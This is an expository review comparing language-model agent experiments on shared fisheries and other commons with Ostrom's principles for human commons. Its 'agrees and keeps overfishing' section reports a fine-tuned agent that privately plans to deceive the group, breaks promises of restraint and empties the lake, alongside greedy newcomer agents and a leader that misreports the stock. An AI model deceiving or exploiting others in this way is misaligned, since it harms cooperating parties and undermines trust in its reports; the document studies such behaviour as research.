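| 20 | 7.5 | 80 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 40 | None is enough |
| 60 | None is enough | 0 | The lake has collapsed |

After the newcomer unexpectedly catches 30 tons once, the others would have to stop fishing entirely to keep the lake at 60 tons while the newcomer goes on taking 30 tons a month. After an unexpected catch of 40 tons, only the newcomer can save the lake, because its next catch could empty it.

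When the other four fish less to make up for the newcomer's catch, they also reward it. Suppose they expect it to take 30 tons a month and take 5 each. Over a year, the newcomer catches 360 tons and each of the others catches 60. If they instead keep taking an equal share of the shrinking safe catch, the lake is empty in the third month, when the newcomer has about 68 tons and the others have 17 each. The four do better by giving way, so a newcomer that expects them to do so has little reason to stop.

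After a surprise, however, if the four give way, they catch nothing for the remaining eleven months, and each ends the year with only the 10 tons from the first month. They would do better to help empty the lake. If all five split the remaining 60 tons at once, each of the four would finish with 22 tons.

### Talking to the newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested a newcomer with GPT-4o, the best model in their baseline. Four agents fished alone for three months, and a fifth joined them in the fourth month. The instructions described the four as locals who care about their village and its people, and the fifth as a newcomer who wants to expand a business, does not care whether any fish remain and is willing to break the rules. The agents could see and discuss every catch, but they had no penalties and did not receive the universalization sentence.

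| Resource | Runs survived, of 5, without and with the newcomer | Survival time (months) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 → 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 98% → 86% |
| Pasture | 1 → 0 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 95% → 87% |
| Pollution | 2 → 0 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 91% → 43% |
| All three | 8 → 5 of 15 (53.3% → 33.3%) | 9.3 → 6.6 | 94.4% → 71.7% |

The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but that is a difference of three runs and could easily be due to chance. All three were in the pasture and the river, which GPT-4o often failed to preserve even without a newcomer. The fishery survived every time, but equality there fell by 12 points.

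The newcomer cannot have caused every collapse in the river runs. These runs lasted 3.4 months on average, and the newcomer first harvested in the fourth month, so at least one river had collapsed before it arrived. The average gain and its spread suggest that two rivers collapsed before it arrived and the other three collapsed in its first month.

The paper also reports that the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units per agent, which probably overstates the loss. It puts the gain in the pasture at 11.5 units per agent, but five agents would have to take about 19 each to exhaust 100 hectares of grass, so the figure seems to leave out the months before the newcomer arrived. In the fishery, groups with a newcomer caught 81 tons per agent. The paper compares this with 109 tons, but that was GPT-4-turbo's result in the standard runs, and GPT-4o's was 71. If GPT-4o played in both conditions,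 groups with a newcomer caught more than groups without one, perhaps because the newcomer took fish that its cautious neighbours would have left.

The standard runs are an imperfect comparison because they had five agents from the start and no instruction to care about the village. A better control would add a fifth agent in the fourth month and give it the same instructions as the other four.

The fishery runs show that talking can restrain a greedy newcomer. In one conversation, the newcomer, Luke, has just taken 40 of the group's 80 tons. John, one of the locals, says Luke's catch is the problem and asks him to change his approach. Luke admits he was "more aggressive" and offers to discuss a more balanced plan. In the run that Piatti and colleagues show as an example of success, the newcomer took much less after its first month.

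A catch of that size leaves 20 tons, which double to 40, so Luke could have emptied the lake the following month. The group survived because he agreed to stop. His instructions may have made that fairly likely, since he still had GovSim's standard goal of long-run income and the newcomer's instructions add only that he does not care about the fish. An agent with both instructions can conclude that it will make more money if the lake lasts.

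### Returning the catch

Talk was much less effective in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In its fishing game, a single adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, brought the stock to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the others. The study then let the group sanction an agent by majority vote, which immediately returned that agent's catch to the pool. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs and p-values below .015.

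Ejecting the outsider and returning its catch after a delay both worked less well. The arithmetic of GovSim's lake suggests why. If the newcomer takes 60 tons and the other four take 10 each, they empty the lake.

- If the group returns the 60 tons at once, they double and the lake is full again.
- If the group ejects the newcomer and lets it keep the fish, nothing is left to regrow.
- If the group returns the 60 tons a month later, they have missed a round of growth. The lake holds 60 tons instead of 100, provided that the game has not already ended.

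Ejecting a newcomer prevents further damage, but it can save the lake only if the newcomer's first catch leaves some fish. If the newcomer takes 30 tons and leaves 30, the stock doubles to 60, and the other four agents can rebuild it by taking 2.5 tons each for a month.

Immediate return puts the newcomer's whole catch back in the lake, so 60 tons remain however large the catch was, as long as the other four take 10 tons each. The newcomer also earns nothing, so an agent that cares about its income has a reason to take less next time. An agent that ignores the penalty still cannot harm the lake while the others keep voting against it.

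Unlike peer punishment, a vote to return a catch takes nothing from the voter and leaves more fish for it to catch later, so agents have less reason to leave enforcement to others.

All this depends on the catch being recoverable. A program can put simulated fish back into a lake, but it can't recover electricity that an agent has used. A rule for a resource like electricity would have to stop agents from taking too much in the first place. Rehm's binding catch caps come close to this, since they don't need a vote on each offence.

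The study also found that two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, could partly restrain the outsider through conversation. It concludes that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on agents responding to one another socially. That fits the arithmetic, since the program returns the fish whether or not the outsider agrees, while conversation works only if it changes the outsider's behaviour.

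### An agent that agrees and keeps overfishing

An agent may agree to every request without changing its behavior. In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson produced such an agent without telling it to be greedy. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented news articles, policy briefs and other documents about how people use AI assistants. One version of the documents described users who mostly want to help others (prosocial), and the other described users who mostly want to exploit others (antisocial). Both covered the same tasks and settings.

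The researchers then put the models into GovSim's fishery under its standard rules, without penalties. One of the five agents was a trained copy, and the other four were reference agents without that training. The trained agent was there from the first month, so it was greedy but not strictly a newcomer.

| Group | Runs that reached month 12 | Mean survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
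| Four reference agents and one prosocial agent | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four reference agents and one antisocial agent | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. In every run, its private notes from that month contained a plan to mislead the others. When they objected, it promised restraint, but it caught more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed a promise.

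Kumar and colleagues reproduce one run in detail. The trained agent, again called Luke, takes 30 tons in the first month. When the others object, he agrees to a limit of 10 tons but privately settles on 12 for the second month, because the excess is small enough to pass as a mistake. After that catch, he apologises and promises to keep to 10, but he plans on 12 again for the third month. By the fourth month only 30 tons are left. Luke takes 15, and the lake collapses.

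The agreed limit of 10 tons per agent was a bigger problem than the 2-ton excess. Luke's first catch had cut the lake to 60 tons, which lowered the safe share to 6 tons per agent. The group had set its limit for a full lake, so honestly keeping to it would not have saved the fish, because five catches of 10 tons would have left only 10 tons in the lake.

Lies like these would also make a vote on restitution harder to use. Anyone can see that 30 tons is too much, but a majority might forgive 12 as an error. A program that recalculates the safe share each month and takes back anything above it would work without anyone having to judge Luke's excuses.

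The researchers trained another model on texts about misaligned AI systems to separate the effect of such texts from that of texts about bad users. Five of the 15 groups with one such agent lasted the full year. This agent hardly ever wrote plans to deceive the others and often described its catch as cooperative. Deception may therefore have made the antisocial agent more destructive, although the two agents could also have differed in how much they caught.

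The training itself seems to have impaired the models somewhat. Some produced text in the wrong format, and additional training reduced but did not eliminate this problem. Groups of five prosocial agents also failed more often than groups of reference agents. But adding a single prosocial agent did almost no harm, so the presence of a retrained model probably does not by itself explain the collapses with one antisocial agent. OLMo-3.1-32B showed a similar trend, but that evidence is weaker because half of its reference groups collapsed without any antisocial agent.

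### When others copy the newcomer

A greedy newcomer can do lasting damage without depleting the shared resource if others see that it earns more and imitate it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a population of 512 users, each with an AI agent playing on their behalf. Users with a "collective" attitude ask for an agent that serves the group, while those with a "selfish" attitude ask for one that serves their own interests.

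Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in ordinary language before the game and translated them into code. Moves during the game come from this code rather than from the models, which made it possible to run very large groups. The agents cannot talk, impose penalties or identify one another. They see only how many of the others showed restraint in the previous round.

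In the common-pool game, n agents share a stock S for 20 rounds. An agent can take S/2n, which is restrained, or S/n, which is twice as much. If c agents show restraint, the stock left after the harvest is:

S′ = S × c / 2n

It then grows, up to the maximum k, to:

S′ + 2 × S′ × (1 − S′/k)

If everyone shows restraint, half of a full stock remains and grows back completely. If everyone takes the larger amount, nothing remains.

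A single selfish agent does much less visible damage in a large group. In a group of four with a full stock, one agent that takes double leaves the next round with 84% of the maximum, compared with 99% in a group of 64. In both groups it earns twice as much as a restrained agent in that round, but in the larger one it bears almost none of the loss.

After playing four games, each user compares results with another user chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is:

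1 / (1 + e^−(other user's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one that scored 0.2 higher about 55% of the time. This bias towards higher earners is weak, but it operates for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

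| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk (enough players must pay to avert a disaster) | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them contain only collective agents. Those groups prosper, and other users copy their members. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 random groups of four has no selfish member, whereas a random group of 64 would practically always have at least one.

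Two of their results suggest another explanation for the high welfare in the common-pool game. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, but welfare in groups of four hardly changed (90%). In those groups, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, almost half of them with the selfish attitude, but Gemini's selfish strategies were mild enough to preserve most of the welfare. The high score therefore depends on which model won as well as on how many users stayed collective.

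Without imitation, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies achieved high welfare in the common-pool game at every group size tested, up to 256 agents. Gemini's reached only about 50% in groups of 64, even with no selfish agents. For all three models, welfare fell as the share of selfish agents grew.

Changing the strength of imitation altered the exact figures, but larger groups were still riskier. The model assumes that users can see one another's payoffs and switch strategies without penalty, which would make selfish strategies spread more easily than they might in practice.

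Relative earnings matter more when agents imitate success. When four agents cut back to make room for a newcomer, the newcomer earns six times as much as they do, so imitators will copy the newcomer. Returning the newcomer's catch leaves the restrained agents with higher earnings, so imitation would favour restraint.

### When newcomers have the votes

If greed spreads within a group, a single greedy newcomer may eventually lead to a greedy majority. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested its vote against only one adversarial agent, so predictions about several rest on arithmetic rather than evidence.

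In a group of five where three votes are enough to return an agent's catch to the lake, three restrained agents can sanction two greedy ones. If three agents are greedy, the restrained members can't sanction anyone, and the majority can use the same power against them. For example, if the lake is down to 60 tons and all five agents take the safe share of 6, the remaining 30 tons grow back to 60. If the majority votes to return the other two agents' catches, 42 tons remain and grow to 84, and the majority can take the extra fish next month.

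Requiring more votes protects the minority but makes it easier to block a sanction.

| Votes needed, of 5 | Most greedy agents the others can still sanction | Fewest greedy agents that can sanction the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

No voting threshold both protects honest agents' catches and prevents greedy newcomers from keeping theirs. If the vote must be unanimous, nobody can take an honest agent's catch, but a single newcomer can veto the return of its own. If three votes are enough, the group can handle two newcomers but has no defence against three.

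The table optimistically assumes that restrained agents always vote for a sanction. In Rehm's fishery, agents voted down almost every law that would remove a named member, and Niranjani and colleagues found that self-governing groups were reluctant to write penalties for their own members. Returning one month's catch is milder than removal, so agents may support it more readily. But if two of four restrained agents withhold their votes, even a lone newcomer escapes a sanction that needs three votes.

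A newcomer may also gain control without a majority. It can mislead the voters, as a fake official announcement did in one of Rehm's experiments, or file false reports against its competitors, as the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study did. Independently checking the catches would limit both tactics.

An automatic cap would depend less on the voters than a system that puts every offence to a vote, but somebody still has to be able to change the cap. In Rehm's game, a majority can repeal any law, so three greedy agents in a group of five could abolish the cap and fish freely. Requiring four votes for repeal would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for an honest group to correct a cap it had set too high.

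## How do the results compare with Ostrom's principles for human commons?

Human communities also have to decide who may change a catch limit and how many members must agree. Elinor Ostrom asked what the most durable of these communities had in common.

### The eight principles

Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that people who share a resource could not organise themselves to protect it, and recommended government control or private ownership. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes how researchers at Indiana University then built a database from the growing number of published case studies. They recorded the condition of each resource, the history of its users, the rules in force and the size of the harvest. They hoped to learn which rules worked best, but the long-lasting cases had no particular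 rules in common.

Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that quite different sets of rules shared, and proposed eight in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Her cases came from countries including Japan, Switzerland, the Philippines, Spain, Sri Lanka and Türkiye, as Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) note in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*.

Ostrom assumed that people make mistakes, adopt norms and adjust their behaviour to what they expect of others. On this view, institutions help by making other people's behaviour more predictable, which allows trust to grow. GovSim's agents also have to guess what the others will do.

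Cox and colleagues tested Ostrom's eight principles on 77 cases from research published after her book. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in total. A case fits a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it.

| Principle | In plain words | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries: users | It is clear who may use the resource. | 53 of 63 |
| 1. Boundaries: resource | It is clear where the resource begins and ends. | 29 of 42 |
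| 2. Fit to local conditions | Limits on when, where, how and how much people take suit the resource. | 25 of 30 |
| 2. Proportionality | People benefit in proportion to the work, materials or money they put in. | 20 of 22 |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them. | 36 of 49 |
| 4. Monitoring | Someone checks the resource and what people take. | 50 of 63 |
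| 4. Accountable monitors | The monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves. | 35 of 38 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its context. | 25 of 36 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. | 32 of 42 |
| 7. Recognition | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. | 35 of 51 |
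| 8. Nested levels | Several layers of organisation share the work of governing. | 34 of 51 |

Every principle fits at least twice as many cases as it misses, and all except nested levels (p = .065) are significantly associated with success. Because most successful communities met most of the principles, the failures are more informative. Among the failed communities, only one of nine had accountable monitors, but 13 of 20 had nested levels and 13 of 20 had outside recognition.

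These are correlations in published case studies. Many lacked information on some principles, and the reviewers followed the original authors' conclusions even when they had a different impression. Causation can also run in the other direction. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated.

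*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the cases to see how the principles work in combination. Successful communities met an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failed ones met 4.3. No single principle was enough for success. The paper states that communities meeting ten or eleven principles always succeeded, but one of its tables shows that, among cases meeting more than nine, 83% of forests and 86% of irrigation systems succeeded.

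The two parts of the second principle, fit to local conditions and proportionality, distinguished successes from failures most clearly, followed by graduated sanctions. Clear rules about who may fish mattered more when the fish were mobile and hard to monitor. These finer conclusions are tentative because only 27 cases had complete information. The measure of success also included equity and collective choice, which overlap with the principles, so part of the association between the principles and success may come from that overlap.

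### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Researchers cannot change one rule and hold everything else constant in a field study, so Ostrom also ran experiments. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk alone (once or repeatedly), fines alone, and the two together. In the combined version, players talked once and could then fine one another in every round.

The benefit of talk depended on how much the players could harvest. According to *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014), groups that could talk reached nearly 100% of the best possible joint profit when their harvesting capacity was small, but only about 60% when it was large. GovSim resembles the large-capacity case, since any agent may ask to take all the fish in the lake. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that in Ostrom's later laboratory work, efficiency rose from 37% without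 talk to between 97% and 100% with repeated talk and self-imposed sanctions.

Marco Janssen, Ostrom and others later ran an experiment in which participants moved figures around a computer screen to collect tokens from a simulated resource that regrew. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a press release about the experiment, reports that talking led to a lasting improvement in the group's results. Fines that also cost the punisher something did not raise the harvest.

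In SanctSim, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared agents with the people studied by Gürerk and colleagues. Those people contributed far more where they could punish, but they were playing a public goods game. When people shared a stock that regrows, fines without communication did not help them either. Some of the disappointing results with agents may therefore come from the lack of communication rather than from the players being language models.

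Talk alone may do less for agents than for people. Ruan and Zhang report that Dante (2025) repeated Ostrom's experiment with five language-model agents, which reached 100% efficiency with both agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only talk. The GovSim comparison is weaker evidence for this, since talk reduced overuse but had no significant effect on survival.

### Restorative enforcement

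The nearest human parallel to returning a greedy agent's catch is restorative justice, which DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues studied in *Learning from regulatory failure* and describe as common in successful human commons. Communities that practise it hear from both enforcers and offenders, try to reconcile them, and warn people before penalising them. Ostrom did not name it among her eight principles, but it combines two of them, graduated sanctions and conflict resolution.

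The experiment had 288 university students manage a simulated resource for real money. Groups began in one of three ways:

- with neither talk nor fines;
- with both talk and fines, which the researchers call lax enforcement;
- with fines but no talk, which was meant to produce abuse.

Half of the groups then received guidance that prompted them to discuss whether and why to use fines.

Groups from the first two conditions soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements. Because these agreements worked fairly well, the groups did not discover how fines could improve on them. Groups that had started with silent fines and received the guidance learned to coordinate their fines and use them sparingly, and their cooperation improved. Those that started the same way but received no guidance held on to early misconceptions, and either gave up enforcement or built cruder systems that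 hindered cooperation.

The human result does not confirm that restitution works, because the students' restorative justice discussions repaired their understanding of enforcement, while restitution in *Restitution Over Deterrence* put fish back in the lake whether or not the offender understood why. The result does suggest trying discussion with agents, by letting a group that has misused its power to take back catches talk about what went wrong before it votes again.

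### The principles and the agent experiments

| Principle | Evidence from agents | Does it agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | A greedy newcomer cut surviving runs from 8 to 5 of 15 (Piatti and colleagues). Ejecting an outsider worked less well than returning its catch (*Restitution Over Deterrence*). | Mixed |
| 2. Fit to local conditions | Farming collapsed in a simulated river basin after an authority set quotas from a poor forecast (Shi, Frantz and colleagues). | Suggestive, but no direct test |
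| 2. Proportionality | GovSim's agents do no work to maintain the lake. | Untested |
| 3. Collective choice | Groups that voted on a norm lasted 27 rounds instead of 16 (Gupta and colleagues). Binding laws brought no clear improvement (Rehm). | Partly |
| 4. Monitoring | Agents depleted a shared biosphere less when they could see how much remained (Bhandary and colleagues). | Yes, in a loosely similar game |
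| 4. Accountable monitors | The survival rate fell by 73% under a king and by 87% under a king that could lie about the pool (Borah). | Yes |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Returning catches improved results 2.7 to 4.3 times (*Restitution Over Deterrence*). Paid punishment slightly lowered contributions (Teo). | Mixed on sanctions, untested on graduation |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Accused agents had no hearing in the reporting systems (Ye and Steinhardt). | Untested |
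| 7. Recognition | No outside government challenged the rules that agents made. | Untested |
| 8. Nested levels | Agents governed themselves at a single level. | Untested |

Most of these experiments add one institution at a time, which is a severe test if the principles work mainly in combination. GovSim's standard fishery meets at least three of the eleven principles, since it has a fixed group of users, a bounded lake and published catches. Failed human communities met about four, and adding only a vote or a fine might not have saved many of them either.

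**Collective choice.** People who use a resource often know things about it that an official does not, and they tend to accept rules they helped to make. Rehm's fishery leaves little room for either advantage. The five agents are copies of one model and see the same lake, so they have little local knowledge to pool, and a program enforces the laws whether or not the agents accept them. In the games of Niranjani and colleagues, groups did better under rules from an automated search than under their own, though the two sets of rules also differed in other ways.

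The right to make rules does not guarantee that a group will make good ones. Rehm's agents drafted laws that could have saved the group and then voted them down. Cox and colleagues describe a similar failure in Tanzania, where one village's assembly of residents was supposed to manage communal grazing but was ineffective at making decisions. Some critics of the principle also warn that powerful people can take over a procedure that looks democratic. A greedy majority in a group of five agents could do the same.

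**Monitoring.** GovSim makes monitoring much easier than it usually is for people, because a moderator with nothing to gain reads out every catch. Some communities work in ways that also make monitoring easier. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section at a time, so it is easy to see who is taking water.

Paid monitors need supervision. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal. In one, local users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the authorities paid the guards, users did not hire or supervise them, and overuse was becoming a problem by the end of the study. AgentElect's competitive leader, which misreported the stock, is a clearer case of a monitor with a reason to lie. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation system addresses the same problem.

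**Sanctions.** Starting with small penalties allows for honest mistakes and keeps offenders in the community. This could also suit language models, many of which overfish because they misjudge how many fish they can take without depleting the lake.

Returning an agent's whole catch is graduated in one sense, because an agent that took more loses more. But it is harsh on small offences. If the fair share is 10 tons and an agent takes 12, returning the whole catch punishes a 2-ton excess with a 12-ton loss, whereas a cap like those in Rehm's fishery removes only the extra 2 tons. Comparing the two on small and large violations would test whether graduation matters for agents.

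A penalty also has to be enforced. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. AgentElect's leaders likewise promised fines that the game gave them no means to impose.

**Fit to local conditions.** Research on human commons emphasizes this principle most, but the agent experiments hardly test it. To see why it matters, suppose the group fishing GovSim's lake takes 50 of 100 tons, and in a bad month the remaining fish increase by only 20%, to 60 tons. If the group keeps its 50-ton limit, 10 tons remain. Even if these double to 20, the group will empty the lake the next month. A limit of half the stock would have allowed a catch of 30 tons, and with normal growth the remaining 30 would have doubled back to 60.

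The safe share in GovSim's universalization sentence changes with the stock, but Piatti and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed quota. Researchers could give some groups a fixed quota and others one that changes with the stock, then vary how fast the fish regrow.

People also judge whether a rule fits their way of life. In Nepal, a town banned villagers from taking anything from a forest where they had traditionally gathered fallen twigs for firewood and leaf litter for their animals, and compliance was very low. A language-model agent has no such customs unless its instructions or training supply them.

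**Boundaries.** Many fishing communities limit catches mainly by keeping outsiders off their fishing grounds. In the newcomer experiments, the researchers decided who joined, and the settled agents could not refuse them. The experiments therefore show what can happen after a boundary fails, but they don't test whether groups do better when they control entry. Human boundaries can also be flexible. Some herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, which a game with five fixed players cannot reproduce.

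### AgentCity's stepwise test

Ruan and Zhang have designed an experiment that includes a mechanism for each of the eight principles. In AgentCity, agents with different owners draw on a finite pool of resources while they cooperate on large projects. The experiment has four versions, each of which adds to the one before:

1. The baseline version only defines the boundary of the pool.
2. The second version adds monitoring and graduated sanctions, which it sets out in the agents' prompts.
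3. The third version lets agents write and vote on binding contracts. Ruan and Zhang link this to fit to local conditions, collective choice and the right to self-government.
4. The full version adds economic incentives and simulated human judges, which are meant to cover conflict resolution and nested levels.

The plan calls for ten runs of each version, each with 200 rounds and 200 agents, of which 60% are cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. At round 100, the researchers would add ten free riders and a coordinated bloc of five voters, remove 20 agents with high reputations and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that the full version will keep the pool above its depletion threshold in more than 90% of rounds. The paper contains no results, which the researchers leave to a companion paper.

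Most steps introduce several principles together, so the experiment could show that a combination works without showing which principle mattered. If agents did better in the third version than in the second, it might be because they wrote the rules, because the rules suited the pool, or because a program enforced them.

The measure of whether agents comply better with their own rules has the same problem. Ruan and Zhang call it the "endogenous compliance premium", but they calculate it by comparing rules enforced by contract with rules stated in prompts. A fairer test would give one group the contracts another group had written and enforce them equally strictly in both groups. The results could then be compared with earlier experiments, cited by DeCaro and colleagues, in which people complied better with rules they had voted on or created.

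### Do agents behave enough like people?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve small open models with published results from human experiments. One test was a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds. Every point a player contributes returns 0.4 points to each of the four players.

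People typically contribute about half their points in the first round and about 15% in the last. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Contributions rose in seven models and stayed the same in three. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, as people's do, but they started much lower, at 15% of its points, and ended at zero.

Human contributions fall partly because people give less when they see others giving less. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that follows this pattern, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Many human institutions exist to stop this kind of decline. If models become more generous without one, an institution has little decline to prevent and may look useless. When GovSim's agents empty the lake in the first month, they do so before seeing how others behave, so the cause cannot be the gradual loss of trust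 seen in human groups.

Punishment also worked differently in models than in people. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, contributions rose when people could punish. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that the models respond to punishment in the opposite way from people, but the correlation could also mean that agents punish more once contributions have fallen.

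Small changes to the prompt had effects as large as those of many institutions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the prompt listed the two choices in reverse order. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut cooperation by 99 points. Many of the GovSim studies used a single wording, so part of a rule's apparent effect may come from how the prompt introduced it.

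Some of the models' resemblance to people may also come from training on text about the same experiments. Bin Tareaf tested this with a game in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, a player that rejects gets nothing, although people often reject low offers. When rejecting earned 40 points instead, a player should have rejected anything lower, but only one of the twelve models moved its threshold to match. Qwen3-32B adopted the usual human threshold of about a third of the total. A model that proposes monitors and graduated fines might likewise be repeating descriptions of successful commons from its training data, without having determined that its own lake needs them.

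These results do not cover the most capable models. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and only one model was trained in reasoning. That model was also the one that set its threshold correctly. The human figures come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, who are imperfect stand-ins for farmers and fishermen.

Agent communities differ from human ones in other ways too. Most of the agent games last fewer than 25 rounds, so a rule has no time to gain respect over a generation. Five copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Villagers bring different experience, depend on one another outside the fishery and may not be able to leave. Such ties can replace formal penalties. Cox and colleagues quote a study of water management in Zimbabwe in which people preferred to spend time reaching consensus, and the most successful village also stood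 out for its social gatherings and other joint activities.

### Why some of the principles could still apply

A shared stock depletes in the same way whether people or language-model agents harvest it. In both cases, a harvest limit will fail if it doesn't adjust when the stock falls, and a penalty will fail if it comes after the stock is gone. Incentives also work similarly to some extent. Most agents in these games are told to care about their own income, and such an agent is a poor choice of monitor if it gains from misreporting.

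The principles have proved useful beyond the communities that inspired them. Cox and colleagues found similar levels of support for them in studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation. Zhou and Ianchenko applied them to two shared problems in computing: the global trade in electronic waste and faulty contributions to Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers and companies develop. They found that the principles tended to appear where governance was successful. Linux has nested levels, for example, because the maintainers of each part review changes before passing them on to its founder, Linus Torvalds. In 2021, its leaders also banned contributions from University of Minnesota email addresses after researchers there deliberately submitted faulty code.

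The two cases show that the principles can describe a community whose members meet mainly online and share something other than fish or water. Groups of working agents would be more like such a community than like a village. However, two cases are limited evidence, and people made the decisions in both.

The principles that rely on human feelings are less certain to transfer to language-model agents. DeCaro and colleagues value hearings and warnings partly because these reduce resentment and revenge, but Teo's agents showed no sign of revenge. If other models behave the same way, a group of agents may have less need to placate offenders, but it will still need a way to correct penalties imposed on the wrong agent.
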